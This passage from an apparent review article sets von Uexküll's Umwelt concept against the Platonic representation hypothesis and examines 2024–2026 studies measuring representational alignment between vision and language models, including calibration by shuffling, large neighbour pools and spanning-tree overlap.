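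A mammal affects its surroundings in hundreds of other ways, but none of them matters to the tick. Von Uexküll concludes that the tick's Umwelt consists of three features and three responses, a count that leaves out the light guiding its climb. He considers this poverty an advantage, because for the tick "certainty is more important than riches". Mammals rarely pass under a tick's twig, and a tick that also responded to birdsong or rustling leaves might let go at the wrong moment. Ticks can survive a long wait for a mammal. He reports that a zoological institute in Rostock kept some alive for eighteen years without food.

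He called the loop between perceiving and acting a functional cycle. The animal senses some property of an object and responds, and the response replaces the original signal with a new one. Dropping onto the fur replaces the smell with touch, and reaching bare skin replaces touch with warmth. The Umwelt is the sum of what the animal perceives and what it does.

A tick, a dog and a walker in the same wood share an environment in the ordinary sense, but their Umwelten differ because they have different senses and different things matter to them. *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?*, an essay in the neuroscience publication The Transmitter, emphasises what matters to the animal, describing an Umwelt as a map of the things an animal can detect and cares about. Von Uexküll points out that the surroundings in which people observe an animal are themselves the human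 Umwelt, so a biologist has no neutral list of everything in the wood from which to pick out the things that belong to the tick's Umwelt.

Which distinctions are worth making also depends on what a system can do. The American psychologist James Gibson used the term "affordances" for what surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. *Objecthood, Agency and Mutualism in Valenced Farm Animal Environments* gives the example of a cliff whose ledges let a goat climb to plants and salt but may offer nothing to cattle. Both animals can see the cliff, but only the goat needs to tell a firm ledge from a loose one.

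In *Mind After Uexküll*, Feiten (2020) distinguishes two senses in which researchers use "Umwelt". In the thinner sense, an Umwelt is the set of physical properties that an organism can perceive and act on. In the fuller sense, it is the world the organism experiences, which its nervous system constructs. Feiten argues that only the fuller sense captures von Uexküll's project, which was to attack the idea that living things are machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, by contrast, treated the Umwelt as an engineering concept that applies even to a bank of lifts. The lifts' Umwelt would be all the situations they have to tell apart.

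The Umwelt hypothesis requires only the thinner sense, because it concerns how systems encode things, not whether they experience them. It also doesn't depend on von Uexküll's belief in an overarching plan of nature, which he preferred to Darwin's theory. Bosch and colleagues instead attribute the fit between animals and their surroundings to evolution, development and learning.

### From animals to networks

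According to Bosch and colleagues, ecological constraints shape a system's Umwelt, which in turn shapes its representations. These constraints are the system's sensors, actions, goals, resources and surroundings. The constraints they name for networks are architecture, training data and learning objectives. The table extends their list to match each constraint on an animal with its nearest counterpart in a network.

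| Constraint | In an animal | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A bee's eyes, which respond to ultraviolet but not to red | The input format, such as small pictures with three colour channels |
| Surroundings | The places and events it encounters | The training data |
| Actions | What its limbs, mouth and voice can do | The possible outputs, such as a class label or the next word |
| Goals | Food, safety, offspring | The training objective |
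| Resources | Energy, brain size, time to react | Number of units, computing power, memory |
| Built-in structure | Wiring and growth that evolution has favoured | The architecture and the learning rule |

The analogy is incomplete because a network that labels photographs has no functional cycle. Its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. Bosch and colleagues suggest that giving artificial systems bodies could lead to different representations. They also mention that brains face constraints that most networks don't, such as limits on wiring and energy. Convolutional networks, for example, reuse the same weights many times, which a brain cannot do.

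Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue on philosophical grounds that what a state represents depends on its function, including how later stages of the system use it. Correlation alone can't settle what a state represents. For example, the state that the smell of butyric acid triggers in a tick's nervous system correlates with the acid, with mammals and with an approaching meal. Alignment scores measure only how similarly two systems arrange items, so they leave open what either system represents. This supports describing representations by what they do, but it isn't evidence that systems with different tasks arrange items differently, since two systems could use the same arrangement for different purposes.

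### Different best solutions for different systems

The Platonic hypothesis needs something close to a global optimum, a single representation that is best for every capable system. Bosch and colleagues think that each system instead finds a compromise between its own constraints. In symbols, the best representation for system s would be

r*ₛ = the representation r that minimises Eₛ(r) + Cₛ(r)

where Eₛ is the error on the tasks that matter to s and Cₛ is the cost to s in energy, time and size. Universality requires r*ₛ to be nearly the same for all capable systems. Bosch and colleagues call these solutions "locally optimal", which can mislead readers who know the term from mathematics. There, a local optimum may be a second-rate solution to a problem that has a better one. Here, each system has a different problem, and its solution may be the best one possible.

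Bosch and colleagues' main example is how much processing sharp vision requires. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze. Processing the whole visual field at that resolution would require a brain about ten times as large. It would also take time, and an animal that waits for a detailed picture of something rushing towards it may not survive. Some styles of hunting require sharp sight, and Bosch and colleagues attribute differences in acuity between predators and prey to such differences in how the animals live.

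Part of this example is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, because brain size limits capacity, and Huh and colleagues also expect small systems to fall short of the optimum in different ways. Under the Umwelt hypothesis, even a hunter and its prey with equally large brains would use them differently, and both would be right to do so. Reaction time is a different kind of limit from brain size, because a larger brain can represent more without being faster.

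An invented example shows how shared constraints lead to partial alignment. Four berries differ in colour (red or green) and size (large or small). One bird can digest only red berries, of any size. A second can digest both colours but can swallow only small berries. A third can eat only small red berries. Each bird represents only the distinctions it needs, so the first represents colour, the second represents size, and the third represents both with equal weight.

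| Pair of birds | Shared distinction | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | None | 0 |
| First and third | Colour | 0.71 |
| Second and third | Size | 0.71 |

All three birds represent the berries as well as they need to, and no bird's arrangement is a faulty copy of another's. The third bird's arrangement has something in common with each of the other two, which have nothing in common with each other. Bosch and colleagues expect this pattern in general, with systems that have similar constraints forming clusters with similar representations. Two people's visual systems may both separate faces from other objects but encode the details of a face differently, and a fly's visual system would have even less in common with either.

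How much alignment to expect also depends on how finely one describes the representations. Allen (2014), in *Umwelt or Umwelten?*, notes that even two animals of the same species are very unlikely to have identical connections to their surroundings or nervous system dynamics. By a strict enough standard, then, no two animals share any representation. But a coarser description can still make sense, such as saying that bats find insects by echolocation, which describes the bat's world in categories that people share.

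### What each hypothesis predicts

| | Platonic hypothesis | Umwelt hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What explains agreement? | Systems approach the same statistical model of reality | Systems share constraints |
| What explains difference? | Too little capacity, too few tasks or data, or inputs that carry different information | Those limits too, but also good adaptation to different constraints |
| What should more scale do? | Increase alignment across designs and modalities, as far as the inputs carry the same information | Increase alignment mainly between systems with similar constraints |
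| What should a system with non-human senses show? | Growing alignment with other capable systems on everything its senses reveal | Alignment on whatever its needs and senses have in common with theirs, and a different arrangement elsewhere |

Bosch and colleagues object that universality treats every difference as noise. This objection doesn't quite apply to Huh and colleagues, who allow for differences between sensors. They also suggest that networks may resemble brains because both face similar tasks and data, and the Umwelt hypothesis would explain the resemblance in the same way.

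The Umwelt hypothesis doesn't rule out universal representations. Bosch and colleagues think it plausible that all animals share some basic features. Vision, touch, whiskers and echolocation supply very different information, but each can reveal a solid object that blocks the way. For Bosch and colleagues, the disagreement is about how common and important universal representations are, and whether they come from overlapping constraints or from a general tendency towards one best model of the world. They don't say how much sharing would contradict their hypothesis.

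The two sides therefore disagree most clearly about systems that receive the same information but have different goals or trade-offs. If two networks learn from the same photographs for different purposes, the Platonic hypothesis predicts that their representations will become more alike as the networks grow and take on more tasks, while the Umwelt hypothesis predicts that some difference will remain as long as the purposes differ.

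### Could any result refute it?

Any two systems share some constraints and differ in others, so a supporter of the Umwelt hypothesis can attribute any agreement to the shared constraints and any disagreement to the different ones. The hypothesis therefore risks fitting every result, and Bosch and colleagues run this risk when they explain why vision and language models agree. These models differ in architecture, data and objective, so the hypothesis would seem to predict little alignment. Bosch and colleagues answer that the constraints overlap at a deeper level, because people chose the data, tasks and designs. They may be right, but they identified the overlap after others had found the alignment.

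To avoid this problem, researchers would have to measure the overlap first. Suppose they gave many pairs of systems a score O for the overlap of their constraints and a score P for their capability, and then fitted

alignment = a + b·O + c·P + d·O·P

The effect of overlap at a given capability is b + d·P. Under the Platonic hypothesis, this effect should shrink towards zero as capability grows, because capable systems would agree whatever their constraints, while under the Umwelt hypothesis it should persist or grow. For example, alignment between small systems might be 0.15 with much overlap and 0.05 with little. If the corresponding scores for large systems were 0.50 and 0.45, they would favour the Platonic hypothesis, while 0.50 and 0.08 would favour the Umwelt hypothesis.

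A single case could also count against the Umwelt hypothesis. One example would be a network that learned only from a bat's echoes, and only to catch insects, but still arranged objects much as image and language models do. If the similarity extended to respects that make no difference to catching insects, shared constraints would be a poor explanation for it.

The main obstacle is the lack of an agreed measure of overlap. Bosch and colleagues leave open which constraints matter, and ask whether alignment depends on biology alone or also on culture, language and personal development. Researchers could therefore adjust the overlap score until it fits the alignment. Bosch and colleagues propose to narrow the choice by testing a wider range of systems, including networks trained on smells or echoes. For now, the Umwelt hypothesis is more a programme of research than a single testable claim.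 The Platonic hypothesis is similarly hard to refute, since its supporters can attribute any disagreement between representations to insufficient capacity or information.

Bosch and colleagues also rely heavily on evidence that systems differ systematically. But failures can be systematic too. A network that is too small for its task, for example, may make the same mistakes in every training run. The evidence therefore has to show that the differences are adaptive, as Bosch and colleagues also claim. Model stitching is one way to check this in networks. Researchers could replace a network's lower layers with layers of the same size and speed from another network, and fit a stitching layer to connect them to the rest. If the network still performed worse on its own task, its original representation would have been better suited to that task.

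### Would more capacity and data remove the differences?

In a footnote on this question, Bosch and colleagues lean towards thinking that systematic differences would remain. They argue that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would not acquire human representations, because its other constraints would still apply.

This is plausible for the bee, whose eyes would still miss red and whose colony would still need nectar. It also works for an example in The Transmitter's essay, the nematode, a tiny worm that can't think about distant objects because it has no means of detecting them. More neurons wouldn't help. But some limits do depend on capacity. The essay's other example is the lamprey, a jawless fish that can't think about types of objects because its brain has too few levels of processing, and adding levels might well change that.

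The first two birds show how representations might still differ once capacity is no longer a limit. Suppose both birds can now represent colour and size. The first still cares mostly about colour, so it places red and green berries three times as far apart as large and small ones. The second does the reverse. The two representations now contain the same information, and a linear map converts one into the other without error. Yet their CKA score is only 0.22, and their neighbour score with k = 1 is 0. For the first bird, the berry most like a small red one is a large red one, and for the second it is a small green one.

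The extra capacity has therefore removed the difference by one measure, but most or all of it remains by two others. With more capacity, the birds could represent both distinctions, but they still had no reason to weight them equally. For that they would need more similar tasks, and the Platonic hypothesis predicts that systems will have more similar tasks as they become more general.

Bosch and colleagues doubt that such speculation helps to explain the current differences between species. That is a fair answer for biology, since a species' brain will not get much larger any time soon, but it is less satisfactory for artificial networks, because developers keep giving them more capacity, data and tasks.

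### Could one model contain every Umwelt?

A sufficiently large model might combine all Umwelten by learning from every kind of sensor and for every kind of goal. Bosch and colleagues reply, in the same footnote, that such a model would need a mechanism to select the information relevant in a given situation. They predict that only subspaces of the model would resemble individual systems.

A simple calculation supports them on resemblance. Suppose the all-inclusive model represents 100 independent distinctions with equal weight, and a bee represents four of them, also equally. The CKA score between the two is √(4/100), or 0.2. The model's representation predicts the bee's perfectly, but the bee's predicts only 4 per cent of the variation in the model's. A neuroscientist who wanted to understand the bee would need more than the model to find out which four distinctions it makes and why.

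The reply is weaker as an objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Huh and colleagues' claim concerns networks that become more capable and more general, and it doesn't require every animal to resemble the final model. A model from which one could derive every Umwelt would be close to the endpoint they have in mind. If several developers independently built such models and the models had similar representations, the Platonic hypothesis would be right about the most general systems, even if the Umwelt hypothesis were right about bees and ticks.

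Such models might still differ. A model trained mostly on echoes and one trained mostly on text could both contain all 100 distinctions but weight them as differently as the two birds do. Selecting subspaces wouldn't settle whether the models had converged, which would depend on whether developers also gave them similar mixtures of data and tasks.

### Does convergent evolution bring universal structure back?

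Animals sometimes evolve similar solutions independently. Photoreceptors, the cells that respond to light, have evolved several times. When separate lineages keep evolving the same solution, the world may seem to favour it.

Bosch and colleagues concede that this could look like a return to universal structure. They answer that constraints can match at a deep level even where most details differ, and that the solution may suit only the few Umwelten that share those constraints. The tick fits this answer, since it lives in the same daylight as the mammals it bites and its skin responds to light, but it survives without eyes.

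But the answer also brings the two hypotheses closer together. Light-sensitive cells are useful to so many animals because light reaches them from the things around them, which is true whatever an animal needs. Solid objects block anything with a body, so a representation of obstacles could be universal both because all animals share the constraint and because solid objects exist. For such basic features, "overlapping constraints" and "a shared reality" may be two descriptions of the same cause. The two explanations differ for distinctions that are equally real but matter to only some of the systems that could make them, such as colour and size for the birds.

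## How far vision and language models agree

Comparing vision and language models is the main test of convergence, because a photograph and its caption share little except their subject. In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported that the two kinds of model become more aligned as they improve. Three teams re-examined that result in 2026 and all found some agreement, but they describe it differently and disagree about whether it is still growing.

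### The 2024 experiments

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. They measured each model's ability on 19 classification tasks, training a linear readout for each task and leaving the rest of the network fixed. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. Models that solved many tasks were more alike than those that solved few.

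This fits the argument that few representations can solve many tasks, but the better models probably had more in common than ability. Of the 78 models, 60 were convolutional networks, many trained on synthetic pictures, and one had random weights. The other 17 were vision transformers trained on large collections of natural pictures. If those transformers made up most of the most able group, the Umwelt hypothesis would also predict agreement within it, because its members shared an architecture and similar data.

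To compare vision with language, the team used language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and vision transformers trained in five ways. Some learned to label pictures, some learned to fill in hidden patches, and the DINOv2 models learned from unlabelled pictures by another self-supervised method. CLIP models learned to match pictures with captions, and the rest were CLIP models trained further on labels. A language model produces a vector for each word or word fragment, so the team averaged these vectors over each of the 1,024 Wikipedia captions. Using only the last vector gave no strong signal.

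Language models aligned more closely with vision models as their language ability improved, measured by how few bits they needed to encode each byte of web text. The relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. But even the best pair, which scored 0.16, shared only about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance.

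CLIP models aligned best with language models, as expected, since they were trained on captions. Further training on image labels lowered their alignment. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts such a drop when the training objective changes. The drop is also consistent with the Platonic hypothesis, because labelling images is a narrower task than matching them with captions.

The team had a language model shorten very detailed picture descriptions to various lengths, and found that the longer versions aligned better with the vision models. Part of the gap between 0.16 and 1 may therefore come from Wikipedia's short captions. Neighbourhood size also mattered. In a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours, the trend was clearest for small neighbourhoods and became less conclusive as they grew to include every item.

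### Why larger networks score higher by chance

Gröger and colleagues found that wide layers and searches across layers inflate raw scores. Larger models tend to have wider layers and more of them, so raw scores can rise with model size even if real agreement doesn't.

Width matters because CKA compares two tables of similarities. In a wide layer, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the table has large values on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere. Any two such tables look alike, even if the layers have nothing to do with each other. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance score grows with the ratio of the width d to the number of items n. If both layers have width d and output independent random noise, linear CKA is roughly

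CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

In the networks tested, the width d ranges from 0.19 to 8 times n. Pure noise would score about 0.16 at the lower end and 0.89 at the upper end. Real networks have lower chance scores, because most of their variation lies along far fewer directions than they have units, but these scores still rise with width. The neighbour score hardly has this problem, because its chance level doesn't depend on width.

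Depth affects the score because the best match is chosen from all pairs of layers. A network with 24 layers and another with 32 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is likely to exceed the highest of ten. In simulations with pure noise, the best CKA score was systematically higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

### Calibration by shuffling

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues measure how well the same two networks score when the captions are attached to the wrong pictures. The procedure has five steps:

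1. Compute the alignment score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions at random, so that each picture gets another picture's caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
3. Compute the scores for all pairs of layers again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat the shuffling, for example 200 times, and sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one. The threshold τ is the value 95 per cent of the way up the list, which is the 191st of 201.
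5. Report (real score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the real score doesn't exceed τ.

Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between pictures and captions, leaving each network's width, depth and geometry unchanged. A perfect score remains 1 after calibration. If a pair of networks has a CKA score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, for example, its calibrated score is 0.20. If the same pair has a neighbour score of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.02, calibration lowers the score only to 0.14.

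Each shuffled run has to repeat the search for the best layers. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, deeper networks still got inflated scores.

They applied the method to the 2024 experiment, with the same 1,024 picture–caption pairs, 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 model pairs). For each measure, they computed the correlation between the alignment score and the language models' ranking by ability. Calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one cloud of points can be rotated and scaled onto another. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

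The raw correlation of 0.86 is compatible with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues report with CKA, because a correlation measures how consistently one quantity rises with another, and even a very small rise can be consistent. Gröger and colleagues describe the global trend as having largely disappeared, which is fair, but the calibrated correlation of 0.45 doesn't exclude a weak one.

They also tested whether models agree on the distances to close neighbours, using a version of CKA that responds only to very similar items. After calibration, this measure showed no alignment. They therefore propose the "Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis", named after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. The hypothesis is that networks converge on which items are near which, but not on the distances between them.

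Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two representations with the same geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods. The reverse doesn't hold, so the Aristotelian claim is weaker. Their reasoning applies to complete matches, but two networks that match only partly can share a few large directions of variation, and so get a high CKA score, even though most items have different nearest neighbours in the two networks.

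The result counts against the strict form of the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that agreement on distances should grow as well. It gives little direct support to the Umwelt hypothesis, because calibration can't show whether the shared neighbourhoods come from a shared reality or from shared constraints.

### A pool of 15 million pictures

Even a well-calibrated score depends on which other items can be neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that a pool of 1,024 items can reveal only broad similarities. If a small pool contains only two cars, a vision model and a language model will probably both choose the second car as the neighbour of the first. In a large pool, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that mentions the same make. Each model then has a better neighbour than before, but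 the two no longer choose the same item.

To test this, the team kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours, first to a million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from the web. They removed near-duplicate pictures and repeated captions. The main comparison was between a DINOv2 model and a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model.

| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
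|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

With the large pool and k = 10, the models share about one neighbour for every twelve queries. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that this is still far above chance, but point out that identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

A larger pool might make the test harder for any two models, so the team compared models of the same modality on pools of up to a million items. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59 to 62 per cent of the items, whatever the size of the pool, and two DINOv2 models for 35 to 45 per cent. Over the same range of pool sizes, scores within a modality fell by at most half, while the score between vision and language at k = 1 fell about fifty-fold. DINOv2 and the vision part of CLIP, which were trained by different methods, agreed less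 than two DINOv2 models did, but their score also fell far less than the score between vision and language.

Agreement between vision and language stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the pool, at k = n/100. The closest 1 per cent is about ten items in a pool of 1,024, but 150,000 in a pool of 15 million. This is a coarse measure in a large pool. If the pool were divided evenly into 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle, the closest 1 per cent would have room for ten entire classes, so two models could agree on it completely without agreeing on anything within a class.

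In the million-item pool, the tendency of better language models to be closer to DINOv2 was likewise no longer clear at k = 10, but it reappeared at k = n/100. The agreement that Huh and colleagues found to grow with language ability is therefore coarse.

The decline persisted when the team selected the best layers again for each pool size, used larger models, or replaced either model with one from another family. Smaller tests comparing text with video and text with sound showed the same pattern. Poor captions weren't the main cause. The team had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write new descriptions of the million Wikipedia pictures, averaging 478 words each, which raised the scores but didn't stop the decline.

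The stable scores within a modality show that the neighbour score need not fall when the pool is large, but they don't separate the effect of using different kinds of data from the effect of receiving different information. Two vision models receive exactly the same picture, and two language models exactly the same words, whereas a picture and its caption always differ in content. The version of the Platonic hypothesis in which shared information limits alignment also predicts some disagreement over details that the caption omits.

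### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the 2024 trend predicts the alignment of newer models. They returned to the original 1,024 items and k = 10 and tested 55 language models, 19 from the 2024 study and 36 others, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a straight line to the 19 older models, whose alignment rose with benchmark score, and used it to predict the alignment of the other 36.

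They judged the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the newer models' average, and negative for worse ones.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R² for the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.66 |
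| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | −1.75 |

On the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the newer models scored higher than the older ones but did not align better with DINOv2, so the old trend line predicted too much alignment. The line did better on the two benchmarks closest to what language models train for, but it failed there too when the team tested models with only basic training separately from those trained further to follow instructions or reason. With calibrated CKA and RSA, it failed to predict the newer models' alignment on all six benchmarks.

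This is the most direct evidence against continuing convergence, but it has two gaps. The only vision models tested were four sizes of DINOv2. If DINOv2 limits alignment, better language models can't raise it further, and the Platonic hypothesis would predict a plateau. Koepke and colleagues leave scaling both kinds of model together to future work. They also tested only language models whose internal vectors outsiders can read, which excludes the leading commercial systems.

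How ability is measured also matters. If special training makes a model better at arithmetic, the Platonic hypothesis doesn't require its representation of a harbour to move closer to a vision model's. Alignment should rise with broader knowledge of the world, and it isn't obvious that GSM8K measures that. But the hypothesis loses some predictive value if it applies only to abilities chosen after the results are known.

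### Several captions for one picture

The original test pairs each picture with one caption, but real pictures and captions don't always match one to one. Before the team removed duplicates, about a quarter of the pictures in the English Wikipedia collection had more than one caption, and 7 per cent of the captions belonged to more than one picture.

Koepke and colleagues studied this with generated datasets that have 12 pictures per caption or 11 captions per picture. The neighbour score at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added pictures, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions. It also fell in a test with real Wikipedia pictures and captions.

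The measure causes most of this decline. If 12 pictures share one caption, many of them are among each other's nearest neighbours in the vision model. The language model has only one vector for that caption, so the caption's nearest neighbours must be other captions. The two lists of neighbours then differ even if both models arrange the world in the same way. CKA and RSA on the same vectors barely changed; CKA, for example, stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as the number of pictures per caption rose from one to 12. A modified neighbour score, which uses a fixed radius around each item and counts all pictures with the same caption as one, also remained stable.

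The many-to-many result is therefore weak evidence against either hypothesis. But it shows that a low neighbour score can reflect how a data set was assembled, so comparing scores from different data sets is risky.

### Broad outlines and finer order

To find out what the models do share, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, whose class labels let them compare agreement between classes with agreement within a class. They had Gemini describe the pictures at several lengths and compared DINOv2 with 12 language models. Their yardstick was the agreement between two good vision models given the same pictures, which they call the vision ceiling. Measured by calibrated RSA, it was about 0.95 between vision models of one family and about 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3.

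Agreement between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of the vision ceiling when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA. The scores differ because CKA gives more weight to the directions in which representations vary most, while the rank-based RSA used here weights every comparison between two distances equally.

The team confirmed this by rebuilding each model's vectors from only its largest directions. The RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with the top three directions and 0.55 with all of them. CKA, in which the same three directions carried 80 per cent of the weight, fell by only 0.01 over the same change. Between two vision models or two language models, neither score fell by more than 0.02. The smaller directions therefore contain structure shared within a modality but not across modalities.

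Missing information seems to explain only part of the gap. Longer descriptions raised agreement between vision and language, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the ceiling. On the original 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, new descriptions of increasing length raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is a difference in organisation, and that vision and language models "occupy distinct *Umwelten*".

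This conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A 500-word description can still leave out the exact curve of a handle or the texture of a wall. The team also averaged each language model's vectors over the whole description, which may blur details that the model encoded. Two language models would still agree well, because the blurring would affect both in the same way. Koepke and colleagues suggest testing whether words can convey everything in a picture by turning pictures into text and back again and checking how much is lost.

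One of their results also fits poorly with the idea that vision and language models disagree mainly about fine detail. Within single classes, where the finest distinctions lie, agreement between vision and language was 77 to 85 per cent of the vision ceiling by RSA. Agreement on the average positions of the classes was 0.79, or 84 per cent of the 0.94 reached by the least similar pair of vision models. Both percentages are well above the 51 to 58 per cent for all pictures together.

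The overall figure may be low because most of the pairs it covers are unrelated pictures. In a sample with 15 pictures from each of 1,000 classes, only about one pair in a thousand belongs to the same class. RSA therefore depends largely on comparisons such as whether a given teapot is farther from a given trout than from a given tractor. Huh and colleagues argued that such comparisons may not matter. The fall in the neighbour score is better evidence of disagreement over detail, because that score is based on the items each model places closest together.

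The ImageNet results are encouraging but incomplete evidence for the Umwelt hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts partial alignment, and the unshared part has a consistent structure, so it isn't just noise. But the hypothesis also holds that unshared structure suits each system's own purposes. The ImageNet experiments did not test whether a language model would predict text less well if its finer distinctions resembled those of a vision model.

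### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

You et al. raise a different objection, that the contrast Gröger et al. found between the neighbour score and CKA could come from either of two differences between the measures. One is scale, since the neighbour score covers each item's surroundings and CKA covers the whole set. The other is that only CKA takes account of how similar the items are.

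To separate the two, one needs a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. You and colleagues use the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the items. One builds it by going through all pairs from the closest to the farthest and linking two items whenever no chain of links connects them yet. With 1,024 items the tree has 1,023 links. The new score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common:

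tree overlap = number of shared links / (n − 1)

You et al. calculated tree overlap for the same 204 pairs of models and the same 1,024 items, with the calibration described above. All pairs scored significantly above chance, and overlap generally rose with the size of both models. Across the pairs, tree overlap and neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the structure that connects the whole set of items.

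They then required the shared links to have similar lengths as well. After rescaling the distances in each model, they gave a shared link with lengths d_X and d_Y the weight

w = exp(−|log(d_X / d_Y)| / τ)

where τ is here a tolerance. A small τ penalises even slight differences in length.

| Tolerance τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent | Share of neighbour score that remains | Share of tree overlap that remains |
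|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.001 | 6% | 5% |

The scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the decline alone means little. The percentages are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed between the two models by 15 to 20 per cent. Whether that difference is large depends on how widely distances vary within each model.

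You et al. tested whether larger models still agree better once distances count, by computing the average rank correlation between size and alignment within each family of models. For language-model size, the correlation was 0.91 with the plain neighbour score, 0.74 at τ = 1 and 0.38 at τ = 0.1. With tree overlap, it was 0.77, 0.65 and 0.39. The correlations for vision-model size were still 0.71 for neighbours and 0.72 for trees at τ = 0.1. At the strictest tolerance, τ = 0.0001, most of these correlations were much weaker, and the one between vision-model size and tree overlap had vanished.

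So agreement on distances grows with model size, as long as the test is tolerant. The strictest settings are less relevant to the Platonic hypothesis, because few would expect such precision from imperfect models trained on imperfectly matched data. The intermediate settings are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, at least for language models, whose size affects agreement much less there than it affects the plain neighbour score.

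### Is the surviving agreement local or coarse?

| Study | What vision and language models share | What they don't share | Largest pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues | Close neighbours | Distances and overall geometry | 1,024 |
| Koepke and colleagues | Broad categories | The closest neighbours and the full order of distances | 15 million |
| You and colleagues | Links between items, both nearby and across the whole set | The lengths of the links | 1,024 |

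The clearest disagreement is over the word "local". Gröger and colleagues call agreement on ten neighbours local because it concerns each item's surroundings. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a pool of only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours cover so wide an area that agreement on them is coarse. They think the local agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that fades both reflect the same coarse overlap.

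They are right about the level of detail, because the stability at k = n/100 and the collapse at k = 10 are hard to explain if models share fine neighbourhoods. The phrase "who is near whom" in the Aristotelian hypothesis is therefore a stronger claim than a test with 1,024 items can support.

But coarseness doesn't explain why calibration affects the measures so differently. Gröger and colleagues applied CKA and the neighbour score to the same items, and only the neighbour score kept a strong trend after calibration. The distinction that You and colleagues draw explains this better, since models could come to agree more on which items belong together without agreeing more on how similar those items are. The two criticisms are compatible, and current evidence fits growing agreement about broad groupings that doesn't extend equally to distances or fine detail.

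The spanning tree can't settle whether the agreement is coarse. It covers the whole set, but the number of items limits its detail, and You and colleagues used 1,024 items in every experiment. The tree is also less independent of the neighbour score than the word "global" suggests. If no distances tie, the tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour. Two items can share such a link, so these links make up at least 512 of the tree's 1,023, or just over half. This overlap probably accounts for much of the 0.968 correlation.

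You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links may join nearby items and say that only the tree as a whole is global. A sharper test would count only the links that connect distant groups. Repeating the analysis with a million items would show whether tree overlap persists in a dense pool. If it behaves like the neighbour score at k = 1, it should fall steeply.

The studies tested different models, which may explain why they also seem to conflict over whether agreement is still growing. Gröger et al. and You et al. used 12 language models from the three families in the 2024 comparison, and among those models the neighbour score rises with ability. The score levels off among the newer models that Koepke et al. added. A relationship that rises at first and then flattens would fit all three studies.

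A third apparent contradiction comes from confusing the level of alignment with its trend. Gröger and colleagues found little convergence in calibrated CKA, whereas Koepke and colleagues obtained calibrated CKA scores as high as 0.82 on the same pictures with long captions. These high scores show that the models share broad structure, but not that better models share more of it.

These results cast little doubt on the Platonic hypothesis's claim that vision and language models align, but they weaken its claim that alignment increases as models improve. Its supporters can still argue that the trend would return with richer data and with improvements in both vision and language models. Huh and colleagues had left open whether differences between the information in images and text limit alignment enough to matter in practice. Koepke and colleagues argue that they do.

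The Umwelt hypothesis more easily explains why the models share a broad outline but differ in the details, though it didn't predict how much they would share or where their agreement would stop. None of the three retests varied the models' senses, data or goals while holding their ability constant, so they can't show that those factors caused the differences.

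## Translating between models without paired examples

Every score in the vision–language comparisons relied on knowing which caption belongs to which picture. A harder test is to align the representations without that information. If two representations have the same shape, a program should be able to work out which points correspond, much as a person could match up two maps of the same towns with the place names removed.

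### Two maps without names

Suppose each map shows three towns that are 30, 40 and 50 kilometres apart. One map may be upside down, but the distances still identify every town, since only one town lies 30 kilometres from one neighbour and 40 from the other. In general, the best match is the pairing π that minimises

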